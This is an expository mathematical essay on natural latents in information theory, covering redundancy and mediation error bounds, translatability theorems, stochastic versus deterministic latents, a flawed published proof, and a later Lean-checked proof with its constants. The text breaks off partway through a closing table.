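Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give a short proof. When there are two possible values, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the best guess is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. Half the entropy equals this error probability at $p=0$, $\tfrac12$ and $1$, and is larger everywhere else. Averaging over what the guesser might see preserves the inequality. For more than two values, they merge two of them into one, apply the result to the shorter list, and then use the two-value case again to separate the merged pair.

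For the toy gas, this raises the guaranteed rate of correct guesses from 93% to 95%, which is the true rate. The two sides are equal when every case is either settled or an even toss-up between two values. Elsewhere the guess does better than its guarantee:

| What someone guesses, and from what | Uncertainty (bits) | Wrong at most | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the first batch, from the second batch | 0.058 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
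| Median of the first batch, from the exact bias | 0.041 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| The shared bit, from the noisy copy | 0.081 | 4.0% | 1% |
| The shared bit, from Bob's record of lost copies | 0.020 | 1% | 1% |

The half-entropy bound on the error probability is weak above one bit of entropy, and at two bits it reaches 1, so it gives no information. In *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, Santhi and Vardy recommend the earlier $2^{-H}$ bound instead, which limits the error probability to at most $1-2^{-H}$ and always stays below 1. The two bounds are equal at one bit, and the half-entropy bound is tighter only below that.

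A low error rate in guessing the latent doesn't guarantee a small redundancy error. Suppose Alice's latent is a string of 1,000 random bits, and an observable contains all of it 99% of the time and is blank otherwise. The best guess from that observable is wrong only 1% of the time, but the blank cases leave all 1,000 bits unknown, so the redundancy error is 10 bits. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, list the standard result in this direction, Fano's inequality, which limits the entropy for a given error rate only if the number of possible values is finite. If Alice tests her latent by checking how often two observables give the same reading, she could find that they almost always agree and still have a poor bound.

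### A thousand small errors

The next example repeats the noisy bit 1,000 times. $X_1$ is a string of 1,000 independent fair bits, and $X_2$ is a copy in which each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong. Alice's latent is the original string and Bob's is the copy. Entropies of independent parts add, so the bound and the true uncertainty are now both about 81 bits.

Bob's latent still leaves about 8% of the information undetermined, but the theorem's guarantee is in absolute bits, and the number of undetermined bits has grown. On average the copy has ten wrong bits, and the chance of a perfect match is about 1 in 23,000. How much this matters depends on what the string is for. Ten wrong bits in a thousand probably won't stop anyone recognising a black-and-white picture, but they would make a password useless.

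To bring the total down to a tenth of a bit, the copying process could get at most about one bit in 190,000 wrong. So a condition that seems easily met for each small concept can fail badly for a large latent that combines many of them. Each extra bit here adds another chance of a copying error, whereas extra flips of the coin in the first example made the median easier to determine, because every flip carried information about the same quantity.

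### Rounding a continuous latent

In the coin example, Bob's latent was an exact real number, which caused no trouble because he had the mediator. Alice has to round the bias before using it as a redund. Otherwise her redundancy error would be infinite, because no finite number of flips determines all the digits of a real number.

Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) describes qualitatively the effect of dropping the later digits of a bias. Those digits stay uncertain even given the data, so dropping them makes the latent easier to determine from either batch. But they also account for some of the dependence between the batches, so mediation gets worse. One reader illustrates this with 32 coins whose biases increase in equal steps. Two hundred flips aren't enough to tell neighbouring coins apart, but they are usually enough to tell whether the bias is above or below one half.

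For the uniform prior and two batches of 1,000 flips, suppose Alice divides the possible biases into equal ranges and her latent is the range that contains the true bias. The errors are approximately:

| Number of ranges | Entropy of the latent (bits) | $\varepsilon_{red}$ (bits) | $\varepsilon_{med}$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
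| 20 | 4.3 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

If Alice only wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, and Bob has an exact mediator, she can choose two ranges and accept a crude concept. If she wants a natural latent, with low errors for both mediation and redundancy, none of these grids is very good. The best has ten ranges, and its $\varepsilon_{med}+2\,\varepsilon_{red}$ is about 1.6 bits. Another latent with the same errors could leave up to about 1.6 of her latent's 3.3 bits undetermined.

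More data doesn't remove this error. With a hundred times as many flips, Alice can use a hundred ranges and have about the same errors. 1.6 bits are still at risk, although they are a smaller share of the latent, which now contains 6.6 bits. The data always leave some digit of the bias only partly determined. But if a latent has a fixed list of possible values, such as the reader's 32 coins or the eight thermostat settings, enough data will make its errors as small as we like.

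### Many observables

Real data often come in pieces too small to determine anything interesting on their own. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. No single roll comes close to determining the bias, but any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. That is enough to satisfy the looser redundancy condition in their March 2025 version.

With this condition, the bound grows with the number of observables. A short proof in the forum post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows why. Once the mediator is known, the observables may still give some information about the redund. The proof bounds each observable's contribution to that information by the sum of three errors, one for mediation, one for redundancy and one for any direct link between the two latents, and then adds up these bounds. For errors of a given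 size, the bound for 1,000 observables is therefore 500 times the bound for two.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, and they expect much better bounds. This leaves fewer error terms, but each one is larger. After 999 rolls, one more roll adds about 0.0036 bits of information about the exact bias, so 1,000 errors of that size total 3.6 bits. After 500 rolls, another 500 add about 2.5 bits, so the two halves total 5 bits, which is worse than treating each roll separately.

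Regrouping the rolls can greatly reduce the bound on mediation error. Suppose Bob forgot that there were two dice and that someone picked one of them before the first roll. His latent then omits one bit that affects every roll. If each roll carries 0.1 bits of information about which die it was, the roll-by-roll bound adds about 0.1 bits for each of the 1,000 rolls, or 100 bits in all. With the rolls grouped into two halves, the bound counts the missing bit only twice.

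Each half of the rolls is also large enough to nearly determine a rounded latent, which makes the simpler and stronger Theorem 1 usable. For example, Alice's latent could be whether the die's probability of showing a six is greater than 1/6, with every combination of the six probabilities equally likely beforehand. This latent has 0.97 bits of entropy. A single roll leaves 0.91 bits of uncertainty, so the bound from any two single rolls is about 1.8 bits, which is more than the latent's total entropy. Half of the rolls leave only about 0.10 bits, so the bound from the two halves is about 0.21 bits.

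## Could a weaker condition guarantee translation?

Theorem 1 shows that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem shows that no weaker condition guarantees this, provided that Alice's latent is a mediator and Bob may use any mediator.

**Theorem 2 (Guaranteed Translatability).** Let Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ be a mediator over $X_1$ and $X_2$. Then

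$$\Lambda^A\text{ is natural}\iff\text{for every }\Lambda^B\text{ there is a function }g\text{ with }\Lambda^A=g(\Lambda^B),$$

where $\Lambda^B$ ranges over every mediator over $X_1$ and $X_2$, in any model that gives the observables the same probabilities as Alice's model does.

The order of the quantifiers allows $g$ to differ for each Bob, so Alice gets a translation from each possible model but no single translation that works for all of them.

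The "if natural" direction is Theorem 1. For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every mediator. A complete copy of $X_1$ is a mediator, as we saw with the left chunk of gas, so Bob could be using $\Lambda^B=X_1$. Then $X_1$ must determine Alice's latent, and by the same argument with $\Lambda^B=X_2$, so must $X_2$. Her latent is therefore a redund, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

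So Alice only has to test two of the infinitely many latents Bob might have. She can do this inside her own model, because both are observables that her model already contains.

The same two Bobs give the approximate version. Write $r_1=H(\Lambda^A\mid X_1)$ and $r_2=H(\Lambda^A\mid X_2)$, and let $\delta$ be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that any exact mediator could leave. Then

$$\max(r_1,r_2)\;\le\;\delta\;\le\;r_1+r_2.$$

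The left side comes from the case where Bob copies the less informative observable, and the right side comes from Theorem 1 with no mediation error. With the blurrier chunks of gas, where $r_1=r_2=0.1$ bits, the best guarantee Alice can have is between 0.1 and 0.2 bits. If Bob's latent may have a mediation error of up to $\varepsilon_{med}$, the upper limit rises by that amount. The lower limit stays the same because the copies are exact mediators and Bob can still use them.

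### Why Alice needs a mediator, and why Bob can't be fixed

Readers commenting on Wentworth and Lorell's forum post objected to the diagram that accompanies the theorem, not to the text. The diagram leaves out two things, and the theorem is false if either is missing.

One assumption is that Alice's latent is a mediator. The guarantee doesn't imply this, and the theorem fails without it, because a constant has the full guarantee but isn't natural. Without the assumption, the same proof shows instead that a latent is a function of every mediator if and only if it is a redund.

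In that sense a weaker condition, redundancy on its own, does guarantee translation, though it lets in latents as empty as the constant.

The diagram also shows a single Bob, but the theorem needs the condition to hold for every possible Bob. Suppose we fix Bob's latent as the complete state of the left chunk, and Alice uses the same latent. Hers is then a mediator and a function of his, but it is far from natural because almost all of it remains unknown given the right chunk. The proof gets redundancy by substituting first $X_1$ and then $X_2$ for Bob's latent, which isn't possible when Bob is fixed.

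### Three observables

The theorem is about a pair of observables, and with more than two the condition really can be weaker. Take three fair, independent bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let

$$X_1=(a,b),\qquad X_2=(b,c),\qquad X_3=(a,c).$$

Alice's latent is all three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It is a mediator, but not a redund, because each observable lacks one of the bits. It is still a function of every mediator Bob could have. Any latent that makes all three observables independent also makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, and both contain $b$, so by Theorem 1 Bob's latent determines $b$. The same argument applied to the other two pairs shows that it also determines $a$ and $c$.

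The proof of Theorem 2 doesn't carry over because a copy of $X_1$ no longer mediates. Given $a$ and $b$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ still share the bit $c$. In the March 2025 version of the paper, which allows any number of observables, Wentworth and Lorell have Bob copy all but one of them. This forces only the looser kind of redundancy, in which Alice can lose any one observable and still recover her latent from the rest.

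For latents that are functions of the observables, this looser condition is also sufficient. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves that, when all errors are zero, Bob's mediator contains all the information such a latent has about the observables, and a function of the observables contains no other information. So with $n$ observables, the exact requirement is that any $n-1$ of them determine Alice's latent. With two observables, this reduces to ordinary redundancy.

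### What if Bob's model has to be compact?

The theorem may seem to rely too heavily on an odd modeller, a Bob who memorises every molecule in the left chunk. Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only "absent further constraints". If Alice knew that Bob's model was simple or well compressed, a weaker condition might be enough.

When an exact natural latent exists, she can't. Suppose one does, and Bob might be using it. The temperature of the toy gas is an example, and he would hardly be odd for using that. Alice's latent must then be a function of the temperature, and since either chunk determines the temperature, either chunk determines her latent. This is the redundancy condition again, and the argument never mentions a Bob who copies a chunk. An approximate natural latent $\Lambda$ works in much the same way. If $\Lambda$ leaves at most $\delta$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent,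 then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid X_i)\;\le\;H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\;\le\;\delta+\varepsilon_{red},$$

so her redundancy error can exceed $\delta$ by no more than the redundancy error of $\Lambda$.

Compression would even push Bob towards the natural latent. In *Exact Common Information*, Kumar, Li and El Gamal (2014) study two people who must each produce one of a pair of correlated variables and who share only a random message. The message has to be a mediator. Its lowest possible entropy is called the common entropy, and the shortest possible message is, on average, less than one bit longer than that. Kumar, Li and El Gamal also prove the exact case of Theorem 1, eleven years before Wentworth and Lorell's paper. Their results imply that if an exact natural latent exists, the common entropy equals the latent's entropy, which is 3 bits for the toy gas. Any mediator with only 3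 bits of entropy is therefore a relabelling of the temperature.

Without a natural latent, the restriction can help Alice a great deal. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, $X_1$ is a fair bit and $X_2$ is a copy of it that is blank with probability $p$. The common entropy is

$$\min\{1,\;H(p)+1-p\},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The first number is the cost of copying $X_1$ and the second is the cost of copying $X_2$. Suppose the copy is blank half the time. Copying $X_1$ costs 1 bit and copying $X_2$ costs 1.5, so the most compressed Bob is one who copies $X_1$ wholesale, and up to relabelling no other mediator is as small.

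If Alice also uses $X_1$, she can translate perfectly from this Bob's latent. But her latent has a redundancy error of half a bit, out of a total of one bit, so it is far from natural. The necessity half of Theorem 2 therefore fails here if Bob must be maximally compressed. Alice can see this in advance, because the common entropy depends only on the distribution of the observables, on which she and Bob agree. Her choice does depend on $p$. Above about 77% blanks, copying $X_2$ takes fewer bits than copying $X_1$, so her latent would have to change.

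This doesn't work for all data, though. Suppose two lamps are never both lit, and the other three combinations are equally likely. Kumar and colleagues give the common entropy of this distribution as $H(1/3)$, about 0.92 bits, which is also the entropy of either lamp. A perfectly compressed Bob could therefore be copying either lamp, and the original proof still works without any odd modellers. Alice's latent would have to be readable from each lamp alone. Only a constant meets that condition, and a constant isn't a mediator here, so no mediator she could use is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent. If she uses the first lamp and Bob uses the second, his latent leaves two thirds of a bit of uncertainty about hers.

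The assumption that Bob has found the smallest mediator is also strong. The joint distribution can be written as a table with a row for each value of $X_1$ and a column for each value of $X_2$. A mediator splits this table into layers that sum to the whole, one for each value of the latent, and within each layer the rows are proportional to one another. If the mediator is a copy of $X_1$, each layer contains one row of the table, and if it is a copy of $X_2$, each layer contains one column. Other mediators can be smaller than these copies, but they may be very hard to find.

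Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, construct tables for which splitting by rows is optimal unless the positive entries contain a rectangular block above a certain size. Deciding whether there is such a block is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Computing the common entropy is therefore NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get within $1/(2N)$ bits of it, where $N$ is the number of positive entries.

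These are worst cases, and much real data may be easier. But the difficulty affects Alice as well as Bob. To exploit Bob's perfect compression, she would need to know the smallest mediator, or at least enough about it to be sure that it determines her own latent. To check redundancy, she only needs to compute two conditional entropies from her own model.

### Translation without a guarantee

Under Theorem 2, a latent that isn't natural may still be translatable. If Alice's latent isn't natural, there is some possible Bob from whose latent she can't recover it, but the actual Bob may be a different one.

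The earlier coin-flip example, where $X_1=(c,a)$ and $X_2=(c,b)$, shows the difference. Alice could use the natural latent $c$ or the pair $(c,a)$, which is a mediator but isn't natural. All four latents listed for Bob are exact mediators.

| Bob's latent | Uncertainty about $c$ (bits) | Uncertainty about $(c,a)$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ and $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 |
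| $c$, $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 |

With the pair, whether Alice succeeds depends on whether Bob happened to keep $a$. She may have good reason to think he did, perhaps because they both learned from the same textbook, and she can check if she is able to inspect his model. But she can't work it out from her own model. This matters most when Bob's model doesn't exist yet, as when a scientist wants today's concepts to carry over to a theory that nobody has written.

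A successful translation between two particular agents also doesn't show that their latents are natural. Alice and Bob might both use $(c,a)$ and understand each other perfectly, but another mind with the same predictions need not share their concept. Carol, for example, could make those predictions using $(c,b)$. She and the other two can recover $c$ from each other's latents, but hers contains no information about $a$.

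## What if the latents contain noise?

Theorem 1 requires each observable to nearly determine Alice's latent, and many ordinary latents are far from meeting this requirement. For example, no number of flips determines every digit of a coin's bias, so Alice had to round the bias before she could use it. The looser redundancy condition of 2023 lets her keep the exact bias, because it only requires one observable to give as much information about the latent as both together would.

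### A definition that ignores noise

A **stochastic natural latent** is a latent for which three quantities are zero, or nearly zero:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \rho_1=I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1),\qquad \rho_2=I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2).$$

The first is the mediation error. The second, $\rho_1$, is the information $X_2$ adds about the latent once $X_1$ is known, and $\rho_2$ is the same with the observables swapped. The definition treats the three variables alike, since each has to make the other two independent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) points out that this makes such latents fairly easy to look for in data, by searching for triples of variables in which each mediates between the other two.

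The old redundancy error is the new one plus a second term:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=\rho_1+H(\Lambda\mid X_1,X_2).$$

The last term is noise, meaning the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing all the data. In the coin example with two batches of 1,000 flips, when the latent is which of ten equal ranges contains the bias, the redundancy error was 0.31 bits. About 0.22 bits of that is noise, and seeing the other batch would remove the other 0.09. If the latent is the exact bias, the noise is infinite, but $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are only about half a bit each, because a second thousand flips improves the estimate only slightly. The mediation error is zero, so the three errors add up to about 1 bit.

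The noise can be an ordinary physical quantity. A reader of the 2025 post gives the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goosebumps. Suppose there are eight equally likely temperatures, and both things happen at the four coldest and neither at the other four. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent with no error. But you still don't know which of four temperatures it is, and those 2 bits are noise.

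Such latents aren't unique, because one can add an unrelated die roll $D$ to any of them. Joining it to the bias $\theta$ leaves the mediation error unchanged, and the chain rule gives

$$I(\theta,D;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\theta;X_1\mid X_2)+I(D;X_1\mid X_2,\theta),$$

and the last term is zero because the die has nothing to do with the flips. So the pair qualifies exactly as well as the bias alone, although the bias leaves 2.58 bits of the pair unknown. Bob could add a million private coin flips to his latent in the same way. No bound on $H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)$ can follow from these three conditions.

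### What two noisy latents still share

The die roll carries no information about the coin flips, so we might hope that two noisy latents carry the same information about the data, and they do if one further condition holds.

**Theorem 3.** Let $\Lambda$ have mediation error $\varepsilon_{med}$, and let $\Lambda'$ have stochastic redundancy errors $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. If the two latents are independent of each other given $X=(X_1,X_2)$, then

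$$I(\Lambda';X\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{med}+\rho_1+\rho_2.$$

The left side is the information about the data that $\Lambda'$ contains and $\Lambda$ lacks. When it is zero, someone who knows $\Lambda$ can't predict the data any better by also learning $\Lambda'$. If both latents are stochastic natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, so they contain the same information about the data.

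The proof follows the proof of Theorem 1 closely. First split the left side by observable:

$$I(\Lambda';X\mid\Lambda)=I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_2\mid\Lambda,X_1).$$

For the second term, enlarge what $\Lambda'$ is compared with and apply the chain rule:

$$I(\Lambda';X_2\mid\Lambda,X_1)\;\le\;I(\Lambda';X_2,\Lambda\mid X_1)=\rho_1+I(\Lambda';\Lambda\mid X).$$

The final piece is zero by the independence condition. For the first term, add $X_2$ on the left, as before:

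$$I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;I(X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda,X_2)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{med}+\rho_2+I(\Lambda';\Lambda\mid X).$$

The last piece is again zero, and the pieces sum to the bound. If the latents aren't independent given the data, the bound rises by $2\,I(\Lambda;\Lambda'\mid X)$.

Suppose Alice and Bob both use the exact bias as their latent, and each independently draws a value for it after seeing all 2,000 flips. Each latent then contains about 4.9 bits of information about the flips. Under Theorem 3, at most 1 bit of the information in Alice's latent can be missing from Bob's, and the actual amount is about half a bit.

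### When the noise is connected

Wentworth and Lorell justified the independence condition in 2023 by pointing to latents that combine a random bit with a bit of the data through XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ.

In the earlier example with three coin flips, $X_1=(c,a)$ and $X_2=(c,b)$. Bob's latent is $c$ and a random bit $r$ that is independent of the data. Alice's latent is $c$ and a bit $s$, which is 1 if $r$ differs from $a$ and 0 otherwise. In Alice's model $s is noise, since it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the observables are. Both latents meet all three conditions with no error, so $\varepsilon_{med}$, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are all zero. But anyone who has both latents can work out $a$ by comparing $r$ with $s$, and neither latent reveals $a$ alone, so $I(\Lambda^A;X\mid\Lambda^B)$ is 1 bit.

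Alice can't rule this out by inspecting her own model, because Bob's latent isn't in it. The problem didn't arise for Theorem 1, because a latent that the data determine has no extra noise that could link it to another latent.

The remedy is **resampling**. Alice looks at the data and draws a fresh value $\tilde\Lambda$ from her own rule $P[\Lambda\mid X]$, using new randomness that is independent of everything else. The fresh latent has the same joint distribution with the data as the old one, so its three errors are the same, but given the data it is independent of whatever Bob has. In the XOR example, she replaces $s$ with a new coin flip, and the comparison with $r$ no longer reveals anything. Wentworth and Lorell rely on this step throughout the March 2025 version of their paper. (Resampling also has a use when the agents' predictions differ, which is a separate problem.)

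Resampling can lose information about things outside the shared data. The resampled temperature of the gas is estimated from the two chunks alone. If the original latent was the gas's real temperature, it was connected to the thermostat dial, the reading on the wall and the heating bill. The resampled temperature is connected to them only through the chunks. So Theorem 3 preserves the information in Alice's latent about the shared data, but not necessarily other information she may have cared about.

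### Two ways to remove the noise

Having seen that the trouble is information unrelated to the data, one could try to delete it. Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 mathematics does this with a **standard form**, which replaces each value of a latent with the distribution over the data that the value implies:

$$\Lambda^*=\big(x\mapsto P[X=x\mid\Lambda]\big).$$

Latent values that imply the same distribution over the observables merge into one. If the latent is the bias together with a die roll, the six versions of each bias imply the same distribution over the flips, so they merge and the latent no longer includes the die roll. In the bathroom example, the four cold temperatures merge into "cold" and the four warm ones into "warm", and either observable determines which of the two it is.

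This works only for values whose predictions are exactly alike. Suppose each number on the die shifted the coin's bias by a different amount, around a millionth. The six versions of each bias would then give slightly different predictions, so the standard form would keep them as separate values. It also can't round the exact bias, because no two biases give the same distribution. Wentworth and Lorell describe a natural latent in standard form as approximately a deterministic function of the data. For the coin, this is true in the sense that the data determine the bias to within a few hundredths, but the remaining uncertainty about the exact bias is infinite when measured in bits.

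The other way is to assume that there isn't much noise, as they did in the June 2024 proof that two stochastic natural latents are then approximately isomorphic. That result also follows from Theorem 1, by writing each redundancy error as its stochastic part plus the noise:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{med}+\rho_1+\rho_2+2\,H(\Lambda'\mid X).$$

The June 2024 result needs no independence condition, because its last term covers any connection the noise could carry. That term is about 0.44 bits for the ten ranges of bias but infinite for the exact bias, so the result gives no useful bound in the case where agents most need one.

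### From a noisy latent to a deterministic one

It may be better to match cruder, noise-free latents than the noisy ones. Alice's exact bias and Bob's bias with a million coin flips can't be translated into each other, but both might determine the same noise-free latent. This approach requires such a latent to exist whenever a noisy one does.

**Theorem 4.** There is a universal constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent $\Lambda$, some function $\Delta=f(X_1,X_2)$ satisfies

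$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Delta)+H(\Delta\mid X_1)+H(\Delta\mid X_2)\;\le\;C\,\big(I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+\rho_1+\rho_2\big).$$

So if a stochastic natural latent with a small total error exists, then so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most $C$ times as large. "Universal" means $C$ doesn't depend on the observables, on how many values they have, or on the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell sketch a short proof for the exact case, where all three errors of $\Lambda$ are zero. Let $f_1(x_1)$ be the distribution of $\Lambda$ given that $X_1=x_1$, and define $f_2(x_2)$ similarly. Since either observable gives as much information about $\Lambda$ as both together, $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ whenever the two values can occur together. Call this common value $\Delta$. Either observable determines $\Delta$, so it is a redund, and by Theorem 1 the mediator $\Lambda$ determines it too.

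It remains to show that $\Delta$ is a mediator. We have

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Delta)\;\le\;I(X_1;\Lambda\mid\Delta)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda,\Delta).$$

The first term is zero because $\Delta$ contains all the information $X_1$ carries about $\Lambda$. The second is zero because $\Lambda$ determines $\Delta$ and makes the observables independent. In the bathroom example, a foggy mirror and goosebumps both imply that the temperature is one of the four cold ones, and $\Delta$ is again whether the temperature is cold or warm.

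This construction no longer works when there are small errors. Each number of heads in a batch gives a slightly different distribution for the bias, and neighbouring distributions overlap, so there is no natural place to cut between them. The proof therefore has to show that some set of cuts does little harm.

It matters that the theorem compares sums. If we require a deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as $\Lambda$, we can't always keep its redundancy errors within a constant factor of $\Lambda$'s. Claude Opus 5 found an example that shows this. Take again the fair bit $X_1$ and the copy $X_2$ that is wrong 1% of the time. The noisy latent is blank 99% of the time and otherwise reveals $X_1$. Its mediation error is 0.910 bits and its redundancy errors add up to 0.0008 bits. A constant latent has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.919 bits, so it doesn't qualify. Every non-constant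 function of the two bits has, as before, redundancy errors of at least 0.081 bits in total, about a hundred times the noisy latent's. Making the blank more common increases this factor without limit.

The noisy latent has an advantage here because a coin flip can decide whether it is a constant or a copy, while a function of the data has to be one or the other. This hardly affects the sum, which is 0.919 bits for the constant and 0.911 bits for the noisy latent. Claude's counterexample also does not rule out a version in which the mediation error may grow by some constant factor.

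### The first proof and its flaw

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 in April 2025 for a proof, hoping for a constant of about 2 or 3. In August they published their own proof, with a constant of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

It had two steps. The first resampled the latent using only one observable, from $P[\Lambda\mid X_1]$ instead of $P[\Lambda\mid X]$. This sets $\rho_1$ to exactly zero, since $X_2$ plays no part in the draw. The second step considered latents of this kind for which no error could be lowered without raising another. It used calculus to show that any two values of such a latent that can occur with the same data give identical predictions about one of the observables. Once those values are merged, the data determine the latent's value.

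The second step depended on the first because, as a coauthor explains in a comment under the post, the best latents don't always have this property unless one starts from a resampled latent. The first step relied on an earlier theorem, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, according to which drawing from one observable could increase the other redundancy error by at most a fixed factor.

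That theorem is false. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty but decided to work through the published proof instead. They found the flaw after about 20 hours, as they recount in Alfred and Jeremy's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The proof used an approximation of the KL divergence that is accurate when two probabilities are close in *ratio*. It then shrank both probabilities towards zero, which brings their difference to zero but leaves their ratio unchanged. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error grew without limit.

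The problem appears in an example with two alarms that are almost always silent. One day in a trillion both ring, and one day in a trillion only the first rings. The latent is whether the second alarm rang. It is an exact mediator, and its only error is $\rho_1=2\times10^{-12}$ bits, because the first alarm rings two days in a trillion and on those days leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the second rang.

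We now resample the latent from the first alarm. If the alarm rings, a coin toss decides whether the new latent is "yes" or "no", and if it is silent, the new latent is "no". Given only that the second alarm is silent, the probability of "yes" is about one in two trillion. Learning that the first alarm rang raises it to one half. KL divergence penalises such a jump by the logarithm of the ratio, so the new $\rho_2$ is about $2\times10^{-11}$ bits, ten times the original error. Rarer alarms can make this factor arbitrarily large.

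The example undermines the proof of Theorem 4 but does not contradict the theorem itself. The original latent in the example is a copy of the second alarm, so it was already deterministic, and its total error is the same under either definition.

In October 2025 Lorell showed that resampling does work with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their halfway mixture $M$:

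$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Neither distribution can give any outcome more than twice the probability that $M$ does, so a very rare outcome can't produce a huge penalty. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so Lorell could bound a sequence of changes by adding up the steps. Each of the resampled latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the original three errors. With the alarms, the new error is about 0.9 times the old one, no matter how rarely they ring. But Theorem 1 relies on conditional entropies, which a small Jensen–Shannon error doesn't limit, and Lorell was unsure whether to change the measure throughout the theory.

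### Searching for counterexamples

Meanwhile, Harwood and Gillen tested the conjecture numerically. For observables and latents with two values each, they found the best stochastic and the best deterministic latent for many distributions. The deterministic latent's total error was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic latent's. They nearly proved that this is the maximum when both observables are evenly split between their two values, but they hadn't ruled out that another stochastic latent has a lower error than the one they analysed. With three values per observable, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, but these searches are less reliable because the optimiser often failed to find the best latents.

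They also tried to prove the conjecture using very simple latents. A constant has a total error of $I(X_1;X_2)$, and a copy of one observable has a total error equal to its entropy given the other. At least one of these errors is small when the observables are nearly independent or when one nearly determines the other. Between these cases, this approach would need to show that every noisy latent also has a sizeable error. Harwood had noted that the redundancy errors of any function of the observables are at most $H(X_2\mid X_1)$ and $H(X_1\mid X_2)$, but this limit is useful only when both entropies are small.

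A reader showed that the three simple latents aren't enough in general. Let each observable be a string of $2k$ random bits, with the first $k$ bits shared and the rest independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent. The constant and both copies each have an error of $k$ bits, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large, so the gap is unbounded. Larger observables need richer functions, and finding them was the hard part. Alfred and Jeremy had no good lead by the end, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

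### The computer-checked proof

Theorem 4 took seven months to prove. Lorell published the proof in August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lorell gave no version in ordinary prose, describing it as unfit to share.

The constant in that proof is 1,771. A machine check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, so the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the conjecture. One reader had independently written a formal version of the same conjecture before Lorell's post appeared, and used Lorell's files to prove that version too.

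Readers soon lowered the constant to 698 and later to 96. Lorell's experiments suggested a value near 1.84, close to Harwood and Gillen's figure, but a reader then used Lean to prove that $C$ must be at least 1.948. The best possible constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96. Lorell expects it to be small, and argues that a proof with a nearly optimal constant would reveal much more about why the theorem is true, because a proof that gives 500 when the answer is 2 probably has little to do with the real reason.

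Working mainly with GPT-5.6, the reader who proved the lower bound also extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The extension covers latents that one can recover from any single observable, latents that require all but one, and every case in between.

### One latent for both agents

Theorem 4 restores uniqueness for agents with noisy latents. Write $S$ for the larger of the two agents' total stochastic errors, and let $\Delta$ be the function of the data with the smallest total deterministic error. Only the distribution of the observables matters for this choice, and Alice and Bob agree on that distribution. Theorem 4 says that the total error of $\Delta$ is at most $C\,S$. Applying Theorem 1 with Alice's latent as the mediator and $\Delta$ as the redund gives

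$$H(\Delta\mid\Lambda^A)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^A)+H(\Delta\mid X_1)+H(\Delta\mid X_2)\;\le\;(C+1)\,S,$$

and the same bound holds for Bob. So both noisy latents nearly determine the same noise-free one. This needs no resampling, because $\Delta$ is a function of the data and has no noise of its own.

Theorem 3 then limits what Alice's latent has in addition:

$$I(\Lambda^A;X\mid\Delta)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid\Delta)+\rho_1+\rho_2\;\le\;(C+1)\,S.$$

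Her latent therefore amounts to $\Delta$ plus something, such as a die roll or the late digits of a bias, that carries almost no information about the data.

Suppose each agent's total error is 0.001 bits. How well someone could guess $\Delta$ from either latent depends heavily on the constant:

| Constant $C$ | Where it comes from | Uncertainty about $\Delta$, at most (bits) | Wrong guesses, at most |
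|---|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | Lorell's first Lean proof | 1.77 | 71% |
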